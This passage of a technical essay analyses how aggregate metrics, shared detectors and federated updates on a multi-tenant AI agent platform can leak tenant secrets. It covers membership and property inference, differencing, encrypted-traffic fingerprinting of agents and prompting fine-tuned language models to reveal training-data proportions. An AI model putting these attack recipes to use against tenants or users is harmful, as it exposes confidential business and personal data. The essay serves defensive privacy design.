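The figure of 4.6 assumes that all 1,040 values are independent, which a tenant's weekly figures are not. A bank with busy agents one week usually has busy agents the next, so the second week largely repeats the evidence of the first. Genetic markers also come in correlated groups, and Visscher and Hill worked out the cost. The difference in expected scores stays the same, but the scores vary more, as if the attacker had fewer values. Their result amounts to replacing d with

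d′ = d / (1 + (d − 1) × r²)

where r² is the average squared correlation over all pairs of values. Moderate correlations are enough to make a large difference. If the 20 metrics are unrelated to one another, but any two weeks of the same metric have a correlation of 0.43, the 1,040 values count as only about 100. The gap falls to √(100/50), or about 1.4. Waiting longer wouldn't help much, because at that correlation even an unlimited number of weeks would count as fewer than 110 values.

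This loss applies to an attacker who simply adds up the products. A more careful attacker could recover some of the lost power by modeling how the weeks depend on one another and testing only the unexpected part of each week's figure. With these correlations, the gap for the 50-tenant cohort would therefore lie between 1.4 and 4.6.

The attacker also needs figures for similar companies to know what is normal. Visscher and Hill find that using a reference group of m companies multiplies d/n by m/(n + m). With 50 reference companies and 50 tenants, this halves d/n and reduces a gap of 4.6 to 3.2. With no reference data, their test has almost no power.

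Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, show that a single reference sample can be enough. Their test multiplies the target's values by the published averages, does the same for one other member of the population, and concludes that the target is in the data if the first sum is much larger. It works even if the publisher has distorted the averages, within limits, so rounding is not a dependable defense. The catch is that the number of values has to grow with n² instead of n. For 50 tenants that means something on the order of 2,500 independent values, more than two years of weekly releases. For five banks, n² is only 25. (Constant factors in the result would raise both numbers.)

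### How often the attacker is right

Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers every cutoff, including ones useless in practice. A stricter measure is the share of members the attacker catches (the true-positive rate) when the share of non-members wrongly called members (the false-positive rate) is fixed at a low level such as 0.1%.

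For the cohort of 50, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the measures compare as follows:

| Independent values | Gap | AUC | Members caught at 5% false positives | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 41% | 5% |
| 1,040 | 4.6 | 0.999 | 99.8% | 93% |

An attacker searching for customers needs a low false-positive rate because most companies are not in the cohort. Suppose someone tests 1,000 banks to find the 50 that use the platform. With 100 independent values and a 5% false-positive rate, the search flags about 20 customers and 48 banks that aren't customers. If the false-positive rate is lowered to 0.1%, it flags about two customers and one bank that isn't. The attack with 100 values is nearly useless for searching, even though its AUC is 0.84. With 1,040 independent values and the same 0.1% rate,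 the search finds 46 customers and makes about one mistake.

The same evidence is more useful to an attacker who suspects one particular tenant. If other clues already make it 50% likely that B is in the cohort, a positive result at the 5% cutoff raises the probability to 89%, even with only 100 independent values.

### Members of pooled DNA samples

Genetics provided the first well-known demonstration. Researchers looking for genes linked to a disease used to publish how common each genetic variant was among their patients, partly because they assumed that averages hid individuals. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) tested this assumption by mixing DNA from people whose genotypes were known. One mixture contained equal amounts of DNA from each of 41 people, and another contained equal amounts from each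 of 47. Others added DNA from 184 more people, so that some individuals made up only about 0.2% of the mixture.

For each of roughly 500,000 markers, Homer and colleagues checked whether the target's genotype was closer to the mixture or to a reference population, then combined the differences. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified all the members with no false positives. In a further test, 50,000 markers separated members from non-members just as well. They could also detect a person from a parent's genotype. The nearest equivalent on an agent platform would be two subsidiaries of one bank that run the same agents. One subsidiary's figures might be enough to detect the other.

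The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to such frequencies. Later work showed that the method was less dependable than the perfect score suggested. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) found that the scores of non-members depend heavily on the method's assumptions, which makes it hard to set a cutoff. In one of Visscher and Hill's simulations, with a sample of 1,000 people but a reference group of only 100, Homer's statistic classed 99.4% of non-members as members, when the intended rate was 5%. Visscher and Hill's own test, which allows for the uncertainty in the reference group, stayed close to 5%.

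Bruce Weir points out in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* that the target may belong to neither the tested sample nor the reference sample. This would be a common problem on agent platforms. If criminals attack many banks in the same week, flags will rise at banks outside the cohort too, and those banks will look like members. An attacker testing for membership would first have to remove industry-wide changes, which requires reference figures from similar banks for the same weeks.

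Geneticists also have far more data per member. Visscher and Hill estimate that the human genome has about 50,000 independent markers. In a study of 1,000 people, that gives 50 markers per person, enough to identify 99% of members with a false-positive rate of one in a million. Identifying 80% of members at a 5% false-positive rate takes about 6 independent values per member, or 300 for a cohort of 50 tenants. The platform in the example publishes more than 300 values a year, but because they are correlated, they may be equivalent to only 100 independent values. A person's genotype also never changes, so geneticists can use a sample from any year, whereas the attacker needs a tenant's figures for the same weeks as the release.

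### Members of travel statistics

Travel records are closer to agent metrics because they are counts of activity over time. Pyrgelis and colleagues used four weeks of trips by 10,000 frequent travelers on London's public transport and three weeks of movements by 534 San Francisco taxis. For every hour, they counted the travelers at each station or the taxis in each square of a map. For each of 150 targets in each dataset, they trained a classifier on totals that included the target and totals that did not, then tested it on new totals.

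In the first experiment, the attacker knew the movements of 1,100 London travelers, including the target, for the week of the release. The best classifier had an average AUC of 0.99 for groups of 10 people, 0.94 for groups of 50 and 0.83 for groups of 100. For groups of 1,000, results were close to random guessing. Taxis were harder to detect, with an AUC of about 0.7 in groups of 50.

In the second experiment, the attacker knew only whether the target had belonged to certain groups in earlier weeks, and what those groups' totals had been. If the groups stayed the same, the AUC was 0.99 even for groups of 9,500 commuters. That result is less alarming because the attacker already knew whether the target was in each group and only had to recognize the group a week later. When the groups changed, the AUC was 0.78 for groups of 100 commuters, and the attack did no better than guessing for groups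 of 1,000. Operators who worry about differencing have a reason to keep cohorts fixed, but a fixed cohort also lets someone who once knew its membership keep recognizing it.

Regular habits made it much easier to detect whether a commuter or taxi was in the data. For commuters in unchanged groups of 1,000, the AUC was 0.97 with a single Monday's data and 0.80 with a single Saturday's. For taxis, which go where their customers want, the best classifier's AUC was only 0.57, even in unchanged groups of 500. Agents that run scheduled jobs probably resemble commuters more than taxis.

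*Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2019) describes a stronger attack from the same team, which showed that the early results understated the risk for large groups. The attack first compressed the totals into the combinations of places and hours that varied most. When the attacker knew the target's movements, the compression raised the average AUC by 65% for London and 46% for San Francisco. The easiest people to detect contributed a lot of data or traveled at unusual times and places. The most detectable Londoners followed a pattern that nobody else shared in about 14 of the week's 168 hours, compared with four hours for the least detectable.

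The 2019 study also tested publishing less detail. In its hardest London test, with unchanged groups of 9,500, replacing hourly totals with weekly ones removed only 31% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. Hiding counts below 10 had no effect, while hiding counts below 40 removed 75% of it. Publishing ranges of 10 instead of exact counts removed 70% to 80% for half the travelers. No single method worked well in both cities while keeping the data useful for every purpose.

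These AUCs shouldn't be applied directly to a small dashboard, because a week of London data had nearly 98,000 counts (583 location categories over 168 hours), compared with 20 values in the platform example. The comparison is fairer if the operator publishes hourly figures for each agent type and tool, which can easily add up to thousands of values a week.

### One record or a whole tenant

A tenant contributes thousands of records, and an attacker can detect its presence much more easily by testing them together than by testing a single record. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured this difference on models that predict the next values in a series. They trained some models on the brain activity of 20 people and others on the electricity use of 20 households, then tried to work out whose data each model had learned from. They attacked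 trained models instead of published averages, but in both cases the evidence builds up over many values.

One of the attacks on the brain data identified 7.4% of individual records at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but it identified every member with no false positives when it combined all of a person's records. On the electricity data, the best attacks identified 6.7% of records and 73% of households. Success rates fell as the number of people grew, but they remained high when the attacker had only a small fraction of a person's records.

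The perfect score should be treated with some caution because each run included only 20 non-members, too few to tell a false-positive rate of zero from one of several percent. The best attacks also relied on practice models whose training data could include the target's own records. Without that advantage, the best whole-person results fell to 42% for brain activity and 13% for electricity. Even so, an operator that tests for leaks one record at a time could wrongly conclude that its tenants are safe.

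### Who knows a tenant's figures

The main objection to this is that few outsiders know a bank's weekly action counts, let alone its flags. According to *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024), companies have dismissed the risk to location data on similar grounds, because earlier attacks required detailed records about many people.

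But a bank's figures do reach people outside the bank. A former employee may have kept monthly reports. The integrator that set up the agents may still receive their alerts. The company that supplies the language model counts every call to bill for it, and a credit bureau sees each lookup that a loan agent makes. Pyrgelis and colleagues list similar possible attackers for location data, including phone companies, app providers and hackers who break into either.

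Most of these people know only some of the values, or know them indirectly, and rough knowledge of many values can be more useful than exact knowledge of a few. If the attacker has a tenth of the 1,040 values, the gap falls from 4.6 to about 1.4, because it is proportional to the square root of the number of values known. If the attacker instead has a stand-in for every value, such as billing records that have a correlation of 0.7 with the real metrics, the gap falls to 0.7 times 4.6, or 3.2.

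Guan and colleagues also removed the need for records about other people. Their attacker estimates a few statistics about typical movement from the published totals and uses them to generate artificial travelers. The attacker then builds practice groups with and without the target and trains a classifier to tell them apart. For groups of 1,000 people, this reached an AUC of 0.99 on unprotected totals from both phone records and geotagged tweets, as good as the older attack that used real records. On the phone data, an attacker who knew a random 10% of the target's visits still reached 0.84, even though the publisher had added noise that would hide any single visit. (Differential privacy for a person's whole history would limit any such test, whatever the attacker knew.)

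Generating artificial tenants would be harder. Location totals show how people typically move, but 20 weekly averages reveal little about how much tenants differ. An attacker would probably have to get that information from industry surveys or other clients. *DeSIA* (2025) presents an attack on small, fixed sets of tables, which are closer to a platform's weekly report. It adapts the attack to test membership, but describes inferring a sensitive attribute as the greater concern for aggregate data.

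The objection is more convincing for some secrets than for others. A former employee or an integrator already knows that the bank uses the platform, so they learn nothing from a test that shows it is a customer. The danger is greater when the attacker knows harmless figures and membership reveals a damaging fact. For example, a credit bureau knows how many lookups B's agents make each week but not whether anyone has attacked them. If the operator publishes detailed activity averages for attacked tenants, the bureau can test whether B is one of them.

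An operator can reduce this risk by publishing very little about any cohort defined by an incident. For a cohort of 10 attacked tenants, publishing 20 weekly metrics for a quarter releases 260 values and gives a gap of up to 5.1. Publishing five quarterly averages instead would give a gap of only 0.7, and other tenants could still learn from them which kinds of misbehavior to look for.

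## What activity levels and timing reveal

A membership test needs many values, but a single metric can supply them if the operator publishes it often enough. The timing of those values also reveals information, because people and schedules determine when a company's agents act. Agents that wait for human approval slow down at lunch and on public holidays. A team testing a new agent causes bursts of activity in the weeks before a launch. During an attack, the number of flags rises, and activity then drops when staff switch the agents off. The pattern also depends on the agent's task. An agent that rechecks a customer list runs steadily until it reaches the end, while one that handles loan applications works in short bursts.

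### Bank B by the minute, hour and week

Suppose bank B's agents take 5,000 actions an hour during 40 office hours, or 200,000 of the week's 300,000 actions. At 2 a.m. every night, they recheck accounts against the sanctions list, which takes 20 minutes and 10,000 actions. They take the other 30,000 actions on nights and weekends, at about 250 an hour. The attack starts at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and adds 13 flags a minute until B's staff switch the agents off at 4 p.m. The staff restart them at 5 p.m., and the agents clear the backlog that evening.

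| B's counts per | What an observer can see | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | Single loan applications on quiet nights, the length of the nightly job, the exact start of the attack and of the response | Nothing yet |
| Hour | Office hours, the size of the nightly job, the one-hour shutdown | Single applications, the length of the nightly job, exact times |
| Week | 300,000 actions and 6,000 flags | Office hours, the nightly job, the day of the attack, the shutdown |

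On a quiet night, B's agents take about four actions a minute, so a burst of 25 actions is probably one loan application, which Quadri estimates produces 20 to 30 log entries. An hourly count merges about ten applications. It still shows the nightly job, and if that job grows from 10,000 actions to 11,000, B probably has about 10% more accounts. The weekly count still shows the incident, but not the job or the shutdown.

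Weekly averages hide how a system's use varies within the week. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a university system that samples the use of its GPUs (the chips that run AI models) every minute but reports it over seven days. The paper notes that academic workloads are intense during training runs and close to zero between experiments. A weekly average of 30% could come from a GPU that is always lightly loaded or from one that runs at full capacity for two days and sits idle for the rest of the week.

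### Recognizing agents in encrypted traffic

Counts per time slot can be enough to identify an agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an observer who shares a user's Wi-Fi network or works at the internet provider. The observer can't read the encrypted messages but can see the time, size and direction of each packet.

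The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each of 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. They also recorded conversations with 166 other GPTs. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes traveling each way in each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts. Different tasks produced visibly different patterns. A web search caused one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary, while image generation began with some text, followed by a wait and then a large burst.

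The network reached an F1 score of 0.87 when every conversation was with one of the 50 known agents, and 0.85 with the 166 unfamiliar agents included. (F1 combines the share of an agent's conversations that the network finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Those scores used all the traffic around a conversation, including requests to outside websites, and fell to 0.82 and 0.81 with only the traffic between the user and the agent service. The network could also tell apart five kinds of behavior, such as analyzing a document or generating an image, although the paper gives the F1 score for this as 0.924 in one place and 0.889 in another.

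Zhang and colleagues tried to infer a user's occupation from the agents that person used. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, the correct category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Across all 923 occupations in a US government database, the figure fell to 58.9%. For 49 real people, it was 69.1%.

The occupation results are weaker evidence than the agent results because they don't come from recorded work traffic. Language models invented the simulated users' habits. The 49 real people ranked the agents they would use at work, and the researchers then added identification errors at the measured rate. Three categories made up 33 of the 49 people, so naming those three every time would have included the right one for 67% of them. The first guess is more informative because it was correct for 46% of the real people, whereas always guessing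 the most common category would have been correct for 27%.

Service providers already combine and pad small pieces of text before sending them, which makes it harder to reconstruct what a chatbot wrote but doesn't hide the pauses and bursts of an agent using tools. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy packets, sending data in batches or reshaping the traffic to look more uniform. All three add delay or extra data, and the researchers say that evaluating them comprehensively is an open challenge.

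### Queues and processor use

Someone who can read a platform's monitoring data doesn't need to intercept any traffic. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, list 193 threats to systems in which agents work together, including several that involve infrastructure metrics. They used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 candidate threats, asked an expert to review them and are still surveying the literature. Their entries on these metrics explain how an attack could work but report no experiments. The table compares these entries with the traffic study.

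| Metric | What an observer might learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing | Which of 50 agents a user is talking to | Demonstrated |
| Queue depth (requests waiting for a model) | Busy hours | Argued, but follows directly from the count |
| Queue depth | Which agents call which others, and in what order | Argued only |
| GPU use by model | Which models are active, and when | Argued, but follows directly from the measurement |
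| Weekly cycles in text processed | Scheduled batch jobs | Argued, and plausible if the cycle is regular |
| Sudden rise in the use of an expensive model | A security incident or high-value work | Argued only, with many other possible causes |

System administrators already read some of these metrics in the same way. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* describes a research computing service whose load figures show how often people use particular models. However, an attacker would have to separate many overlapping requests to reconstruct a whole workflow from queue depth, and Nguyen and colleagues don't show that this is possible.

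These metrics also leave the machines that produce them. In *Agora* (2026), a project in which outside contributors train a language model together, each contributor's machine regularly sends its GPU use, bandwidth and other figures to the operator's gateway. The data feed a public dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues add that companies often leave internal monitoring pages open without a password.

The observers in all these cases see the fine-grained signal of one user or one system rather than a weekly average over several tenants, so an F1 score of 0.87 doesn't measure how well anyone could pick bank B out of the five-bank total.

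### Rhythms that survive pooling

An hourly total for the cohort would still show much of B's activity pattern. Suppose the other four banks have the same office hours as B but run their nightly jobs at different times. At 2 a.m. they take about 400 actions between them while B takes 10,000, so B accounts for 96% of the total. When B shuts down for an hour on Wednesday at 4 p.m., the total falls from about 13,300 actions an hour to 8,300 because B's 5,000 are missing.

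In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed how much more information about individuals can survive when the totals are very detailed. They took one week of movements from 100,000 customers of a Chinese mobile operator and two weeks from 15,500 users of a phone app. They reduced both datasets to the number of people at each cell tower in each half hour, then tried to recover individual paths from those counts alone.

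The problem is to decide which person in one half hour is the same as which person in the next. At night, the attack assumes that people stay where they are. During the day, it assumes that they keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction:

predicted location = current location + (current location − previous location)

A standard matching algorithm then links people across the two half hours to minimize the total distance between predicted and actual locations. Finally, the attack joins one day's path to the next day's by finding paths that visit similar towers at similar frequencies. This works because people repeat their routines and those routines differ from person to person.

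The recovered paths were 91% correct for the app and 73% for the operator. More than 95% of them could be told apart by their two most visited places alone. Those places are usually home and work, so someone who knew where a person lived and worked could probably pick out that person's path.

These accuracy figures are somewhat inflated. The researchers compared each recovered path with the real path it most resembled, and they filled gaps in the records by interpolating between known locations, which probably made the paths smoother and easier to follow. Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of people. In a separate test, it fell from 99% for 1,000 people to about 50% for 100,000, although the paper's main result for 100,000 people is 73%.

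Xu and colleagues expect other statistics to have the same weakness if each contributor's pattern is regular and distinctive. Companies' agents may well meet both conditions. But the attack also relied on each person being in exactly one of thousands of places at a time. A bank adds thousands of actions to every total, and a single weekly total isn't divided into anything like places. The method would need major changes to work on agent counts, and it would need a detailed release, such as hourly totals for every tool and agent type.

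### The Strava heat map

In 2017 Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, published a world map of its users' combined activity. The map covered more than 1 billion journeys, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Global Heatmap*. It carried no names, but in January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out on Twitter that it made US military bases easy to identify. The Intercept (2018) reported that this led people to disclose the supposed locations of many low-profile outposts.

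The bases stood out because almost nobody else nearby used the app. Fortune (2018) explained that North American and European cities had too much activity to analyze easily by eye, but in a war zone only soldiers and aid workers were likely to wear expensive fitness trackers. Similarly, B's nightly job stands out at 2 a.m. because few others are using the platform then.

Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) points out that Strava's original map could show the patrol path of a single soldier, and that satellite images already showed most of the sites. Strava later limited the map to areas that several people used, according to IAPP's *Strava updates heat map operations for greater privacy*, and restricted street-level detail to registered users. The current minimum is five people, according to the5krunner's *Strava Heatmaps vs Competition* (2026).

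That minimum would hide the lone soldier but not the base. If 200 soldiers run around the same perimeter, the map can show a bright loop that exposes the base without revealing anything about any one soldier, and more runners only make the loop brighter. Similarly, hiding individual loan applicants would not hide B's incident, so the operator has to treat the whole tenant as the protected unit.

Other features can then link a group's activity to individuals. *You Can Run, But You Cannot Hide* (2019) describes how a registered user could trace a route from the heat map, upload it as a race segment and see a leaderboard of people who had run it. On an agent platform, someone could use a public customer list or a status page to link an unusual total to a bank.

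### Coarser bins, delay and rounding

Strava now builds its free map from the previous twelve months of activity and updates it monthly, according to *A global framework to estimate urban spatial cycling patterns* (2026). This hides when people exercise but still shows where. Subscribers can also see maps of the last seven days and of activity at night, which reveal some of that timing.

Longer time bins have a similar effect on the five banks. They hide B's schedule quickly but its incident only slowly, and they delay the warning to the other banks:

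| Flag total per | Normal | With B's incident | Increase | Time from start of attack to end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 59 | 839 | 14-fold | 1 hour |
| Day | 630 | 5,310 | 8-fold | 14 hours |
| Week | 3,520 | 8,200 | 2.3-fold | 4.6 days |
| Quarter | 45,760 | 50,440 | 10% | Up to 13 weeks |

Readers could easily mistake the quarterly rise of 10% for growth or a change in settings.

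Longer time bins do not reliably stop an attacker who looks for patterns. When Xu and colleagues lengthened their time slots from 30 minutes to three hours, the accuracy of recovering individual paths rose from 73% to 82%, probably because people's movements are more predictable over longer periods. Merging cell towers into large districts raised accuracy to 89% but cut the share of unique paths from 95% to 62%, which made the recovered paths harder to match to a person. For agent metrics, this suggests that an operator may gain more privacy by merging tools and agent types than by merging hours.

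Publishing hourly totals a week late doesn't change the figures, so anyone can still find the nightly job and the shutdown. But an attacker can no longer watch the totals to see whether B has noticed the attack, and an investor can't use them to trade on the incident that day. The longest wait for a warning is the period each total covers plus the delay, so a weekly total published two days late could arrive nine days after an attack begins.

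Rounding the hourly totals can't hide the attack from outsiders without also hiding it from the banks that need the warning. Rounded to the nearest 1,000, a normal hour's 59 flags become 0 and the attack's 839 become 1,000, so the attack is still obvious. Rounded to the nearest 2,000, both become 0, and nobody can see it.

Some uses of fine-grained data don't require releasing it. The service in *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) starts another copy of a model when waiting times have stayed above five seconds for 30 seconds. Weekly figures would be useless for this, but nobody outside the service needs to see the waiting times. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) warns that common monitoring tools can miss rapid changes in GPU use. That is a reason to measure GPU use more often, but it doesn't justify publishing the figures more often.

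An operator can also publish different metrics on different schedules. Other banks need to know quickly that an attack is under way, but they don't need to know B's working hours. Publishing flag totals daily and action totals quarterly would warn them at the end of the first day while hiding the nightly job and the shutdown. But the banks couldn't compute a daily anomaly rate, so they would sometimes mistake a busy day for an attack.

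## What shared models and policy updates reveal

A platform's operator can also share what it has learned without publishing totals. After an attack on one bank, it might send every tenant a retrained detector, a new alert threshold or a recommendation to tighten a rule. Each of these can reveal something about the attacked bank.

An alert threshold is the simplest case. Suppose the operator tells tenants to raise an alarm when their anomaly rate exceeds three times the cohort's pooled rate. The threshold is 1.32% in a quiet week and 3.075% after B's incident. Any bank that knows the formula can divide 3.075% by three to get the pooled rate of 1.025%, then subtract its own figures as before. If the operator used three times the median bank's rate instead, the threshold would rise only from 1.32% to 1.5%, however bad B's week was. The median is also better for security, because a threshold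 based on the pooled rate makes every bank's alarm less sensitive when one of them is under attack.

### One round of federated learning

Sharing a detector releases much more data than sharing a threshold, because a detector can have millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Federated learning lets tenants train a detector together without pooling their logs.

In the round Kale describes, a coordinator selects a cohort of tenants and sends each one the current model. Each tenant checks the task's settings, trains the model on its own logs and calculates its update, which is how much each parameter changed. The tenant shrinks the update if it exceeds a set size, and may add noise. An aggregation service combines the updates, and the coordinator decides whether to apply the result to the shared model. The next round starts from the new version. If the shared model is a large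 language model, tenants usually train only a small add-on called an adapter. Kale warns that the adapter can still leak information about local data.

The standard method weights each tenant's update by its share of the training data:

new parameter = old parameter + w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B + … + w_E × u_E

Here w is a bank's share of the data and u is its update. Suppose one parameter controls how suspicious the detector is of a tool call that follows an uploaded document. After the attack, B's training raises it by 0.80, while each of the other banks raises it by 0.04. B supplies 37.5% of the actions, so the shared parameter rises by

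0.375 × 0.80 + 0.625 × 0.04 = 0.325

In a quiet week the parameter would have risen by 0.04. If A assumes that C, D and E moved it as little as A did, A can subtract the four's combined contribution of 0.025 and divide the rest by 0.375 to get B's 0.80. A could tell from the flag total that something happened that week, but this parameter also shows how the attackers got in.

Parameters in a real neural network rarely have such clear meanings. An attacker therefore has to learn from examples which patterns in a model go with which facts about its training data.

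### Inferring a property of another tenant's data

Property inference means learning a fact about a contributor's data as a whole, such as the share of bank B's loans that go to businesses. (A membership test asks only whether B contributed.) *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) explains that researchers originally defined it as telling apart two possible worlds, in which a group makes up a smaller or a larger share of the training data. Bank A could try this as follows:

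1. Collect loan records similar to B's, perhaps from A's own past business.
2. Draw many training sets from them, half with 33% business loans and half with 67%.
3. Add A's own contribution to each set and train a copy of the shared detector on it. These copies are called shadow models.
4. Run the same test cases through every shadow model and record the scores.
5. Train a simple classifier to tell from the scores which share of business loans a shadow model had learned from.
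6. Run the test cases through the real detector and give its scores to the classifier.

Early versions of the attack needed detailed access to the model or its training. In 2019, Melis and colleagues demonstrated property inference in federated learning with an attacker who sees gradients, the parameter changes that training calculates from a batch of records. A batch might contain only 32 records, so the attacker learns much more detail than someone who sees only the finished model.

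*Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) showed that access to the finished model can be enough to infer properties of another party's data. In the main experiments, two parties contributed equal amounts of data to one model and could then only send it queries. One party acted as the attacker but didn't tamper with its own data or the training. It trained 100 shadow models, sent the real model up to 1,000 queries, and guessed whether a sensitive attribute was split 33:67 or 67:33 in the other party's data. Random guesses would be right half the time.

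| The shared model predicts | Attribute the attacker infers | Accuracy with the attribute in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education level | Income | 98% | 96% |
| Education level | Gender | 83% | 81% |
| Whether product reviews are positive | Product type | 86% | 72% |
| Local crime rate | Income | 78% | 60% |
| Whether a patient stays in the hospital | Number of medical claims | 75% | 71% |
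| Whether a doctor's review is positive | The doctor's specialty | Not tested | 74% |
| Whether a patient stays in the hospital | Gender | 61% | 59% |

Across all experiments, accuracy ranged from 61% to 98% when the attribute was included in training and from 59% to 96% when it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test datasets, half with each split, so scores near 60% are only weak evidence of a leak.

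Leaving out the attribute often made little difference because other columns contained much of the same information. In the census data, income was correlated with 9 of the 11 other columns. The same could happen with an agent detector that has no field for loan type. If business loans involve longer documents and more credit checks, a detector trained mostly on business loans will treat those patterns as normal. Bank A could test for this by running sessions with those patterns through the detector and checking how suspicious it rates them.

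To see what the leak depends on, Zhang and colleagues also added an artificial attribute whose correlations they could control. The attack was right at least 74% of the time when the attribute was correlated with what the model predicts, but usually close to 50% of the time when it was correlated only with a few of the many inputs. An anomaly detector is therefore more likely to reveal facts connected with anomalies, such as how often a bank handles sanctions cases, than facts that have little to do with them.

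In a harder test, the attacker had to pick the attribute's share from five options, ranging from 10% to 90%. For gender, the attacker was right 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another test, a third party joined and the attacker compared the models from before and after, much as an outsider compares two totals when B leaves the platform. The attacker correctly inferred the newcomer's majority gender 87% of the time in one case where it matched the earlier party's, but only 63% of the time in a case where it differed. The 63% figure is the better guide, because the attacker assumes the newcomer resembles the earlier party unless the majority in the combined data changes.

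An attack is easy when there are only two parties with equal shares. With more parties, an attacker may detect a property without knowing whose data it comes from, a limitation of such attacks that Melis and colleagues also noted. In a cohort of 50 similar banks, Bank A would mostly learn about the average of the other 49. Bank B is more exposed in the five-bank cohort because it supplies half of the actions that don't come from A.

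This attack uses only the finished model, so hiding the updates from the operator doesn't prevent it. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists property inference as possible even with secure aggregation. Zhang and colleagues write that differential privacy for single records doesn't protect such properties either, since a useful model is supposed to learn general patterns in the data.

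*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) distinguishes property inference from learning a confidential fact about a particular person. It considers federated learning riskier when a participant's data concern only one or a few people, such as health readings from one person's phone. That reasoning is less reassuring for companies, because a bank's mix of customers is itself a business secret. Sharing carries that risk, but it improved the honest party's model performance by between 0.58% and 5.9% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

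### Asking a language model about its training data

According to *QuanText* (2026), most research on property inference targets classifiers, which include many anomaly detectors. A platform might also continue training a language model on tenants' records, which is called fine-tuning. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. They give the example of a hospital that wants to hide what fraction of its patients have a sensitive disease.

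Their simpler attack needs no shadow models. The attacker sends the model a prompt such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects many replies and counts how many have the property of interest. If 13% of the generated conversations concern digestive disorders, the attacker estimates that 13% of the training conversations did too. The attack worked well when the model had learned to write whole conversations, or when both the patient's question and the doctor's answer revealed the property.

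A different attack was particularly effective when the model had learned only to write the doctor's answers and the property appeared mainly in patients' questions. The attacker fine-tuned shadow models on data with known shares of the property, then learned how those shares affected the frequency of certain words. To do this, the attacker must know the original model, the training method and the size of the training set, and must have similar data. An operator might well tell its tenants the first three.

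Huang and colleagues attacked models trained on one dataset, not on data from several identifiable companies. On a shared platform, the same attack would therefore reveal the mix across the whole cohort. It would approximate one tenant's mix only if that tenant supplied most of the records or the attacker could subtract the others' contributions.

### Grouping companies by their updates

An operator that receives each tenant's update separately can learn about that tenant directly. Röder, Babu and Schleif (2026) used this in *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* to find organizations that the same attackers had targeted. They split recordings of 13 botnet campaigns among 10 simulated organizations, giving each one parts of three to five campaigns. Each organization also had a list of threat indicators, here the internet addresses of attackers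 it had observed.

Each organization trained a small detector on its own traffic. It then ran a further round of training that taught the model to treat traffic matching its indicators as similar. It added the two sets of parameter changes together and sent the sum to the server. The server compared every pair of updates, gᵢ and gⱼ, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ × ‖gⱼ‖)

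The result is 1 if two updates change all the parameters in the same proportions and 0 if the changes are unrelated. The server grouped organizations with similar updates together.

In the best round, the groups matched the real campaigns with a score of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. But ordinary federated learning, without the added indicators, also scored 0.97. Over the first seven rounds, the average score was 0.85 with the indicators and 0.80 without them, and this difference was well within the variation between runs. The organizations' ordinary updates already contained most of the information about which attacks they had seen.

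The detector performed poorly. Its F1 score, averaged over malicious and normal traffic, was 0.50 with the indicators and 0.49 without them, compared with 0.48 for a detector that an organization trained alone. Only 2.2% of the traffic was malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 0.49. Even when a model is of little use to tenants, the operator can still learn from its training which of them have been attacked.

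The conditions favored the server. It had access to every individual update, which secure aggregation would prevent. When organizations made 10 training passes over their data per round instead of one, the best score fell below 0.40. On another dataset, where attacks in the same category didn't share infrastructure, the best score was 0.58 and varied widely between runs. The server also used a different similarity cutoff for each dataset, although the paper describes the pipeline as having no dataset-specific tuning. An operator that doesn't know the right cutoff might do worse.

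Röder and colleagues warn that a list of which organizations share attackers is itself sensitive. For the five banks, the list could show that B and D had the same intruder even if neither had told its customers.

Updates can also reveal how a client's training data divide among categories. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes a server that infers these proportions from changes in a model's last layer. An agent detector might have categories such as data leaks and forbidden tool calls, so the proportions would reveal what kinds of problems a bank has been having.

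Removing the banks' names from updates may not keep them anonymous for long. *IntraShuffler* (2026) links anonymous updates from the same client across rounds, because the client's data keep pushing the model in similar directions even when the client adds noise. A bank whose agents do the same work every week would tend to produce such a pattern.

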